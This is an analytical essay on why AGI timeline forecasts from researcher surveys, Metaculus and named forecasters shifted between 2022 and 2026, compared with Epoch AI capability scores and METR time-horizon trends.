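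In the 2023 forecasts, the probability of high-level machine intelligence rose from 10% by 2027 to 50% by 2047, or 2 percentage points a year. The probability of full automation of labour rose from 10% by 2037 to 50% by 2116, or about half a point a year. If every researcher became 10 points more confident about both, the 50% date would move roughly five years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and roughly 20 years earlier for full automation. The actual shifts have about this ratio. The two dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, then another 5 and 18 years earlier by December 2024. The 48-year shift may therefore reflect no greater change in researchers' confidence than the 13-year one.

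Part of the fall reversed an earlier move in the other direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for full automation of labour had moved 28 years later, so the 2023 date was only 20 years earlier than the 2016 one. For 15 of the 18 tasks in the original survey, researchers still gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

### What individuals said

A few people have publicly explained why they changed their minds, which surveys of changing groups can't show. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who had bet against short timelines, conceded the bet in March 2023, before it was due. He said he had shortened his timelines a few months earlier, partly because of ChatGPT.

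Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google that May. He told Cade Metz of The New York Times that he had once expected AI to take 30 to 50 years, or even longer, to become smarter than people, but no longer did. According to Metz, Hinton's view had changed in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much more data. He had come to think these systems were better than the brain in some ways, though still worse in others.

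ChatGPT had less effect on some people who already followed language models. In an online forum discussion about whether it had changed members' timelines, one said his date for AGI had hardly moved, although he now expected less general AI to transform schools and other institutions sooner. Another had seen earlier language models and barely changed her forecast, but said short timelines had started to feel much more real. These are only a few comments from people who chose to reply, but they suggest that a visible jump can change how seriously someone takes a forecast without changing the forecast itself.

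### Did the releases cause the change?

Much of the fall in Metaculus forecasts came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Hadshar records the forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release.

| Metaculus question | About spring 2022 | 31 October 2022 | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | October 2042 | 2028 | January 2026 |
| General system | Mid-2057 | 2040 | October 2031 |

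About two-thirds of the change for the general system, and more than four-fifths for the weaker one, happened before the public could use ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues also cite 2039 as the Metaculus median for 2023. If that figure dates from the first weeks of the year, as seems likely, the forecast had barely moved since October, and most of the remaining drop came around the time of GPT-4.

The forecast date for AGI drifted later during 2021 and then dropped sharply. Readers who plotted the whole series disagreed about whether the drop began in December 2021 or some months later, because individual forecasts varied so much. One of them fitted a straight line to the series and found that the date was moving 5.5 years earlier per year, which implied AGI in October 2025. With a line that started in 2022, the date moved 16 years earlier per year, which implied AGI on 31 October 2023. AGI had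 not arrived by either date, so the speed at which people revise a forecast is a poor guide to when the event will happen.

Forecasters had plenty of other news to react to in the first half of 2022:

- Google researchers showed that language models solve more problems when prompted to work through them step by step, and Google announced PaLM, a much larger language model.
- DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed with Chinchilla that a smaller model trained on more text could beat larger ones.
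- OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions.
- DeepMind announced Flamingo, which answers questions about images, and Gato, a single model that could play video games, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Gato was not especially good at most of these tasks, but it was directly relevant to a question that required one system to do everything. Few people outside the field used Gato or most of the other systems.

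The researchers' forecasts moved later. AI Impacts began its 2022 survey after all of these announcements, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was still only a year earlier than in 2016. Over the next 14 months, it moved 13 years earlier. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. One plausible explanation is that Metaculus forecasters, who follow such questions as a hobby or a job, reacted to technical papers, while most researchers reconsidered only after a product had made the progress hard to ignore. But two widely publicised letters about AI risk and the first serious moves towards regulation also came during those 14 months, and the surveys can't separate their effects from those of ChatGPT or GPT-4.

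New forecasters could also have moved the Metaculus date without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 200 people have a median of 2045, and then 300 newcomers, excited by a new chatbot, all give dates before 2035. The median for the whole group is now before 2035. According to The Decoder, the number of people forecasting the weaker system grew from about 20 to 747 over the whole life of the question, but it is unclear how many joined in the year of the steep fall.

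Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it independently. The methods are different, but the people using them read one another's work. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, some teams said they expected AI sooner partly because other forecasts had recently moved earlier. When forecasters rely on one another's forecasts like this, their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

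### A partial before-and-after test

That tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ended a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute had recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could change them until 31 October 2022. The institute sent them a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023.

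Only one question relevant to AI timelines appeared in both the tournament and the follow-up survey. Participants estimated the chance that, in some year before 2100, the world economy will be more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. Growth that fast would probably require AI to do much of the world's work. The tournament figures below include only people who later answered the follow-up survey.

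| Group | Median in tournament | Median in follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

As a group, the AI experts became far more sceptical as ChatGPT was becoming famous, but 18 of the 23 had not answered this question in the tournament, and they could account for the entire fall in the group's forecast. There were more superforecasters, and their median hardly moved, though more than half of them were also new to the question.

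The follow-up survey offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork, so people may have given it less thought. Some of them may also have answered in November, before ChatGPT existed. Someone could also expect AGI much sooner than before and still doubt that the economy would ever grow by 15% in a year.

The superforecasters' answers were also inconsistent. In the same survey, they gave a 3.8% chance of this growth by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. That gap is about three times as large as the change in their forecasts between the tournament and the follow-up, so a small reaction to ChatGPT would have been impossible to detect.

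## Why did forecasts lengthen after GPT-5 and shorten again in 2026?

Surveys show that forecast dates moved but seldom show why. The records for 2025 and 2026 are better, because several people who follow AI closely pushed back their dates for AGI, brought them forward again within months, and published their reasons each time. There is fairly good evidence that they shortened their forecasts because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 impressed them in the winter of 2025–26. Disappointment with GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a weaker explanation for the earlier lengthening, because some of the best-known forecasts had begun to lengthen six months before its release and the forecasters mostly gave other reasons.

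### Reasoning models raise expectations

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 and demonstrated o3 that December. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's test results were well beyond what people expected at the time, but that the product arrived slowly and seemed underwhelming by comparison. The excitement about o3 therefore began with published scores, before the public could use the model.

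The heads of the AI companies became much more confident that winter. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said ten years in the autumn, now said three to five. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses" was quite likely within two or three years.

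Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, was also excited. He attributes the excitement to a hope that training on checkable problems would improve models at other tasks too. Training language models to follow instructions had already made them better at nearly everything users asked for. If the new training generalised as widely, a model that had learned to reason about mathematics would soon be able to book a flight or organise an event.

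### The lengthening began before GPT-5

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have kept unusually full records of their forecasts. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians up to January 2026. The last row is derived from their April 2026 statement that both dates had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

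| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, when enthusiasm for reasoning models was near its peak. His main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real research. He suspected that disappointing news about larger training runs had also made him more willing to believe it. Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July, a month before GPT-5. He had found errors in the group's forecasting model, and he also cited "downlift", apparently referring to the METR trial in which AI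 slowed experienced programmers.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had also explained his doubts in June. He argued that large companies were holding back from AI because it was hard to get ordinary, humanlike work out of language models, not because the companies were stuffy. Part of the difficulty, he said, was that the models do not learn on the job as a new employee does.

Wiblin also describes some technical disappointments that year. Reasoning models became much better at mathematics and code but not at booking flights. One senior employee of an AI company told him that this had lengthened his timeline because it ruled out one way progress might have been very fast. Analysts also came to think that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to work on each question. A company can increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute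 once, but there are not enough chips to repeat an increase of that size every year. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power very inefficiently, since a model may write hundreds of pages and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

### What GPT-5 changed

GPT-5 was badly received, and not only by the Reddit users who missed GPT-4o. Wiblin heard, mostly from journalists and academics, that it was a massive failure which proved that AI progress had more or less stopped. He thought this was plainly wrong, because GPT-5 was on the existing ECI trend. The essay *GPT-5* was more positive, describing the model in its subtitle as a small step for intelligence but "a giant leap for normal people". Another essay from the period, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, also rejected the idea that AI had hit a wall.

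After GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell from about 50% to 45%. He gave these estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), published by Redwood Research.

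He had thought it plausible that the best models would have a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and finally completing training runs much larger than GPT-4's. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons had still doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record, but much of that speedup might have come from a single jump when o3 came out.

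He expected time horizons to double every 170 days from then on. At that rate, they would grow from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to two working weeks (80 hours) in about five doublings, or roughly 870 days, around the start of 2028. But he thought full automation would require much more. Models would first have to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month, which was four years away at the same rate. He then allowed about two more years for AI to take over research engineering, and between three months and a year and a half for the rest of the research. Reaching even the month-long tasks by the start of 2028 would require horizons to double about every 96 days. He gave that roughly a 25% chance, and thought the later steps would probably take well over another year.

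Greenblatt's timeline lengthened after a year of faster-than-usual progress because he had allowed for a leap that didn't come. Suppose, for illustration, that he had given a leap in 2025 a one in three chance, and had put the chance of full automation by 2029 at 45% with a leap and 15% without one. His overall figure would have been 25%, and it would have fallen to 15% once the year ended without a leap. The same year made him a little more confident that fast progress would continue into the 2030s, which is partly why his figure for 2033 fell so much less.

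A reader objected that we might learn little from GPT-5, since OpenAI could have built it to be cheap to run rather than to impress. Greenblatt replied that his change of mind "isn't mostly from GPT-5" (Redwood Research, 2025). The release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned that year. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with the post after talking to Greenblatt, and put his own median for AGI at the end of 2029.

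By October the mood was gloomier still. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, called AI agents "slop" and said they would need another decade to work properly, as Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, retells it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.)

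### A five-year change in a model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from the trend in METR's time horizons. The forecaster guesses what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, then extends the trend to that point. The model adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power, AI's help to its own developers, and the possibility that horizons double faster as they grow.

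The results depend heavily on that last assumption. With Kokotajlo's other settings, full automation of coding arrives in 2029 if the doublings of horizons get faster, and in 2034 if they continue at a constant rate. If that constant rate is the roughly four-month doubling of recent models, it arrives in 2030.

With Lifland's middle settings, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031 for a slightly more demanding milestone, an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers. The group broke down the difference of nearly five years as follows.

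| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how horizons grow | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as staff | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years clearly came from new capability data, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier settings implied. This calculation left out Opus 4.5, which had done well at the 50% level. The assumption of slower growth in computing power and staff may also rest partly on news. Most of the rest came from correcting the old model, which left out the fact that improvements to AI software get harder to find and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research between the present and the milestone.

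The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. In April 2025, Lifland distrusted the old model enough to forecast this milestone for 2030, although the model's output was December 2028. In December 2025, by contrast, Kokotajlo still felt that full automation of coding could not be more than five years off, but he mostly followed the new model over his intuition and then added a year for caution.

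Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. The Guardian and several others compared 2027, which the group had considered the single most likely year, with the new model's median. Forecasts like these include a small chance of a very long wait, so the median usually comes well after the most likely year, and the comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their mind. Some articles also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo when they came from Lifland's settings.

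Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He wrote that he would shorten his timeline if horizons kept growing at their current pace or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026.

### Coding agents start to work

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Programmers used it mainly through Claude Code, and during December thousands of them reported that they could leave it to work on a substantial project unsupervised. Wiblin argues that mistakes at each step had become so rare that handing over a well-specified job was quicker than doing it oneself. As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. He later said that his explanation of the long timelines, recorded on 29 January 2026, might be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

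Karpathy's tone changed within two months. In late December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He said he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools of roughly the past year, and that failing to do so felt like a lack of skill (reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman, *Karpathy*, 2026). By February he was describing a sudden change, saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December (reported in The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*).

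The two accounts differ on how much of the jump came from the models and how much from learning to use them. Karpathy was describing his own work as a programmer. He had clearly dropped the view that agents were useless, but he gave no new date for AGI in these remarks.

### The forecasts shorten

By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists these reasons:

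- METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, with a faster trend.
- Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast growth seen since 2024.
- After more analysis of the data, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.
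- Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year.
- Events had followed *AI 2027* at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, which would put the automated coder in 2028.
- Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research even sooner, though the group gave this little weight.

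They also made minor changes to other settings. Of the two largest changes, lowering the requirement from three years to one saves roughly 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. The other, a shorter doubling time, would cut the time for ten further doublings from 55 months to 40. Lifland's date moved about as much as Kokotajlo's even though Lifland did not lower the requirement, so the faster trend probably accounts for most of the shift in both dates. However, a change in the rate moves a more distant date further.

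Greenblatt also raised his probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). The increase is partly due to an easier milestone. Under his earlier definition of full automation, his estimate was perhaps 26%, almost exactly what it had been at the start of 2025. But less than three years now remained before the deadline, down from four, so he must have expected faster progress than he had at the start of 2025.

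Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both beat his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 beat them again. A single such model would not have changed his forecast much. He also ran his own tests, using software that coordinated many AI agents. On two programming projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years, the agents did the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of useful work, though their code was poor. On a hard AI research task, they made the equivalent of a few days to just over a week of progress, and they were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue.

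Greenblatt concluded that he had underestimated AI on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He had expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was about 20 times as long. An AI can write tests for such a task and keep correcting its work until the tests pass, so its mistakes rarely make it fail the task.

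A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offered another explanation, that these jobs are easy to split among a large team of people who know little about the whole. If that is the main reason for the results, they are weaker evidence about work that cannot be divided, which probably includes most AI research. This is a strong objection to reading "months of work" literally. Greenblatt said that little AI research fits his easy-to-verify category and that the models' judgement was improving more slowly than their other abilities. The commenter still agreed that the evidence favoured shorter timelines.

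On 3 July 2026, Wiblin wrote that his own forecast had shortened by about one year. In January he had said he would be shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, and that it would start to look plausible in 2029 or 2030. By July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. Useful agents had come about a year earlier than he had expected, and AI revenue had grown much faster. Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research, and its Mythos model was ahead of the trend. He had also been wrong to think that AI was becoming too expensive to run. Redwood Research had found that on METR's tasks the cost stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge, even as the tasks grew longer.

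He weighed these against AI's poor performance at messy work. An AI that managed a café in Stockholm had hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it sometimes failed to order food, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their forecasts slightly again in August 2026. By then they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI doubled their speed, that the gain over working without AI would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. Going from a twofold to a twentyfold speedup means the gain grows from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. This is close to his April date, though it came from a different kind of evidence. They also specified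 that their dates assumed development as fast as technology allows, with no deliberate slowdown. They had not settled this before, so a change as small as August's could come from the new wording.

### A later date can mean a shorter wait

The much larger group of forecasters on Metaculus also moved their predictions to later dates during 2025, and had moved them only partly back by July 2026. They were answering the stricter question, which asks about a general AI system that can also assemble a car. The first row repeats the forecast made after GPT-4, the next two come from Wiblin, and the last comes from Metaculus's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

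| Date of forecast | Median date | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | About 8½ years |
| January 2025 | July 2031 | 6½ years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | Nearly 8 years |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6¼ years |

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for AGI moved 15 months later. But 18 months had passed, so forecasters expected a wait three months shorter than they had at the start.

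Forecasts move somewhat later as time passes without AGI, even if forecasters learn nothing else. For example, a forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive between the start of 2026 and the end of 2035, and thinks every year equally likely, has a median of the start of 2031, five years away. If 2026 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her probability is spread over the remaining nine years. Her median moves six months later, to mid-2031, which is then four and a half years away. This effect is far too small to explain the 28-month delay on Metaculus during 2025, so those forecasters really had become more pessimistic.

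The easier question, about a "weakly general" system, shows the effect more clearly. After GPT-4, the median date was January 2026. By July 2026, it was August 2028. Forecasters in 2023 had been too optimistic, at least about a single system that meets every condition on the list. But the expected wait had fallen from about two years and nine months to just over two years, even though someone who saw only the two dates might think that progress had gone backwards.

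### Product, trend or model?

None of these forecasters gave a full breakdown of how much their forecasts changed because they used a product, followed a measured trend or revised a method, but their reasons allow a rough one.

| Change | Experience of products | Measured trend | Revised model or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Little | Most | Little |
| AI Futures model, December 2025 (5 years later) | None stated | At least 0.6 years | Most of the rest |
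| Kokotajlo, April 2026 (about 1½ years earlier) | About 6 months | Most of the rest | Little |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Large | Large | Some |
| Wiblin, July 2026 (about 1 year earlier) | Large | None from METR's trend | Some |

Karpathy changed his view entirely because of products, but that view was about agents. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an automated coder, citing how impressive Opus 4.6 was. The lower requirement shortens his forecast by six months, or somewhat less if doublings get faster, as he expects.

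Wiblin and the AI Futures Project drew different conclusions from the same METR data. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their timelines mainly because the data showed a doubling every four months, and they had assumed 5.5 months. Wiblin had already expected four, so the new measurements did not change his forecast.

Greenblatt's forecast shortened by more than the measured trend can explain. A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* calculated that AI would reach month-long tasks in February 2029 if 80% horizons doubled every 125 days, a rate based on the latest models. That was about six months sooner than Greenblatt had implied after GPT-5, but his median date for automating AI research was now about two years earlier. The other year and a half must have come from something else, such as how quickly he expected progress to accelerate or how much work he thought would remain once AI could do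 month-long tasks.

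## Do visible jumps show up in the capability data?

GPT-4 was both a visible jump and a large gain in measured capability. After that, public reactions often didn't match test scores. Progress sped up in 2024, but few people outside the field noticed. GPT-5 disappointed users although it kept to the faster pace. Claude Opus 4.5 convinced many programmers that agents worked, but it did not set a record on the ECI.

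### Records and reactions

The scores in this table come from an Epoch AI list that runs to the summer of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index's statistical method changed on 4 November 2026, so newer versions may give somewhat different numbers.

| Release | Date | ECI | Rise in the record | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Unclear | AGI forecasts moved years earlier |
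| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | Complaints about late features |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | Mostly from specialists |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | Heads of AI companies grew more confident |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | Widespread disappointment |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | None | Programmers left agents to work alone |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | Some users described a leap |

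The model behind the first ChatGPT is not on the list, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with any estimate from before 2023. The nearest substitute is the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 113. GPT-4 scored 13 points higher, a gap close to a year of progress at the recent pace. People who shortened their timelines in the spring of 2023 were responding to a real gain in capability.

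After GPT-4, the top score hardly moved for a year. Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points on 29 February 2024, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top as the longest of any model. AI Impacts surveyed researchers during this period, in October 2023, and found that their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved 13 years earlier. The researchers may still have been adjusting their forecasts to GPT-4, but extrapolating from the months since its release would have led them to predict almost no progress.

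It is uncertain how flat that year was, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts GPT-4 at 122. The lower figure could come from the new method, or Globaia may have used the June 2023 version, which scored 121.9 on the older list. If 122 is right, models improved more between GPT-4 and mid-2024 than the table suggests.

### An acceleration that few people noticed

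Epoch AI found that the record rose by about 8 points per year until April 2024 and about 15 per year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calls this a 90% acceleration and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speedup, and two separate straight lines fitted those three best.

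No release in April 2024 caused anything like the stir over ChatGPT. A new version of GPT-4 Turbo set the record that month, raising it by 1.1 points. The large gains came five and eight months later with o1-mini and o1, the first reasoning models. A fitted break can easily come before the biggest gains, because the fitting procedure selects the date that best divides the whole series, and the slow rise after the flat year had begun that spring. Nobody could have identified the break at the time, since Epoch AI's analysis included models from as late as November 2025.

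Epoch AI has also given different start dates for the faster growth. Its *Machine Learning Trends*, last updated in December 2025, put that growth at 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. The 2026 list starts from September 2024 and separates reasoning models, whose record rose by 14 points a year, from other models, whose record rose by 6. On that reading, the other models never sped up, and reasoning models overtook them.

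*General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, raises the more basic objection that the size of an ECI point depends on modelling assumptions. IQ has the same problem, since the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. People also choose benchmarks partly in response to the models they have, so the 2024 acceleration might partly reflect which tests they chose. These are good reasons not to treat 90% as an exact figure, but they are less persuasive as an explanation of the whole acceleration, because progress on METR's measure, which uses human working time, also sped up that year.

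### Were GPT-5 and its successors on trend?

If the record rises by a steady 15 points a year, we can check whether a release was on trend by adding 15 points to an earlier record for each year that passed and comparing the result with the best score on the later date.

| Starting record | Later date | Expected | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, 136.6 | 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) | 150.2 | 150.0 | On trend |
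| o1, 142.7 | 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) | 152.2 | 150.0 | 2.2 below |
| GPT-5, 150.0 | 5 February 2026 | 157.5 | 156.2 | 1.3 below |
| GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 156.2 | About 1 above |
| GPT-5, 150.0 | 9 June 2026 | 162.6 | 162.5 | On trend |

GPT-5 looks like an ordinary release measured from o1-mini, and like a slight slowdown measured from o1. This is because o1 was about 2 points above the line from o1-mini, and models that follow an unusually strong one tend to look weak. Someone who became excited about AI when o1 came out in December 2024 would unknowingly be comparing later models with a high starting point.

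The gap of 2.2 points is also too small to prove a slowdown. Epoch AI's interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7. At 13 points a year, the low end of the estimated range, the line from o1 comes within a point of GPT-5. GPT-5's score has no interval because Epoch AI defines it as 150 and uses the data to estimate how far below it the earlier models were.

The first two rows are somewhat circular, because Epoch AI included GPT-5 in the data it used to estimate the rate of 15 points. The last row is a fairer test, because Epoch AI had its estimate by December 2025 and the row shows the record six months later. That record was almost exactly at the level projected from GPT-5 at that rate.

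The general index shows no sign of a break in the winter of 2025–26. On 5 February 2026, the record was within about a point of the trend from either starting point. About three weeks later, Karpathy wrote that coding agents had barely worked before December.

The data for late 2026 are less clear. Globaia gives the highest score as 174, but a rise of 15 points a year from GPT-5 would take the record to only 171 by 31 December, so progress may have sped up again. But the scale is set by only two models, fixed at 130 and 150, so a new statistical method could also stretch the scores above 150 without any change in the models.

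### Users compare a model with the one they had before

Few users switch to whichever model holds the record, so most notice how the new version of their usual product differs from the old one. That difference can be much larger or smaller than the rise in the record.

Programmers who used Claude saw unusually fast progress. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 scored 144.4 in August 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in November and Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February 2026, a gain of about 10.5 points in six months, or 21 a year. Over the same period the record rose by 8.7 points, from o3-pro's 147.5 to 156.2. Claude gained more because it started behind the record and was catching up, which explains a small part of what these programmers took for an acceleration in AI.

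Catching up mattered much more with Fable 5. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Boris Cherny, the Anthropic employee who created Claude Code, as calling it the biggest step he had felt since Opus 4.5. Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* quotes an outsider, the business professor Ethan Mollick, who described "a very real leap over every model I have used before". Fable 5 was only 0.8 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but almost 5 points above Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a 5.7% gain over Opus 4.8 on a different index, at double the price, and suggests that the improvement might be slim.

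GPT-5 is harder to explain this way. It scored 20 points more than GPT-4o, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, but many people still wanted GPT-4o back. This was partly because they missed GPT-4o's manner, which no benchmark in the index measures. Another reason may be that a product doesn't always give people the model at its best. For example, GPT-5.5 Instant, a quicker version of GPT-5.5, scored 143.6, while GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, a gap equal to about a year of progress.

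By late 2026, many users had stopped noticing improvements in the leading models. Fable 5.2 was one of the two leaders on the ECI that November, but thezvi wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it was not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. The difference showed on long or difficult tasks. Yet when Epoch AI tried both ECI leaders on its own staff's work, neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

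### How fast do time horizons double?

METR's time horizons mostly measure coding agents, so they might show a break that doesn't appear in the general index. These horizons have grown quickly, but published estimates of their doubling time range from about three and a half to seven months.

| Models included | Doubling time | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original estimate | About 7 months | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
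| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | METR |
| Since 2024 or 2025 only | About 3½ months | *METR Time Horizons* |

METR later corrected its calculations, and Poleg, who charts the results, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days for the 129-day figure.

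Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of start date. If horizons doubled every 212 days from 2019 to the end of 2023, and every 107 days in 2024 and 2025, the average doubling time over all seven years would be 166 days. It would be 142 days measured from the start of 2022, and 107 days measured from the start of 2024. All three figures are correct for the same history, but they lead to very different forecasts. From a horizon of 12 hours, another year of growth gives about 46 hours if horizons double every 188 days, and about 120 hours at the fastest rate.

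If growth sped up, the recent rate is the better guide to the next year or two. But a later start date leaves fewer models, so one or two lucky results can change the estimated rate. When METR first suggested that growth might have accelerated in 2024, it had data from only six models. The estimate since 2023 is a sensible compromise for most purposes, although it also mixes a slower period with a faster one.

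### How revised measurements changed the story

In January 2026 METR switched to a new set of tasks and new software for running them, and its estimates changed even for models that had not. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the trend since 2023 became steeper, and its doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The new doubling time was still within the old estimate's margin of error.

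The revision affects both episodes that moved forecasts in 2025. It raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, so some of the disappointment came from the earlier measurement. The new figure is still short of the eight hours that Ryan Greenblatt had thought plausible, but by a factor of about 2.3 instead of 3.5. His eight hours referred to the old tasks, so the comparison is rough.

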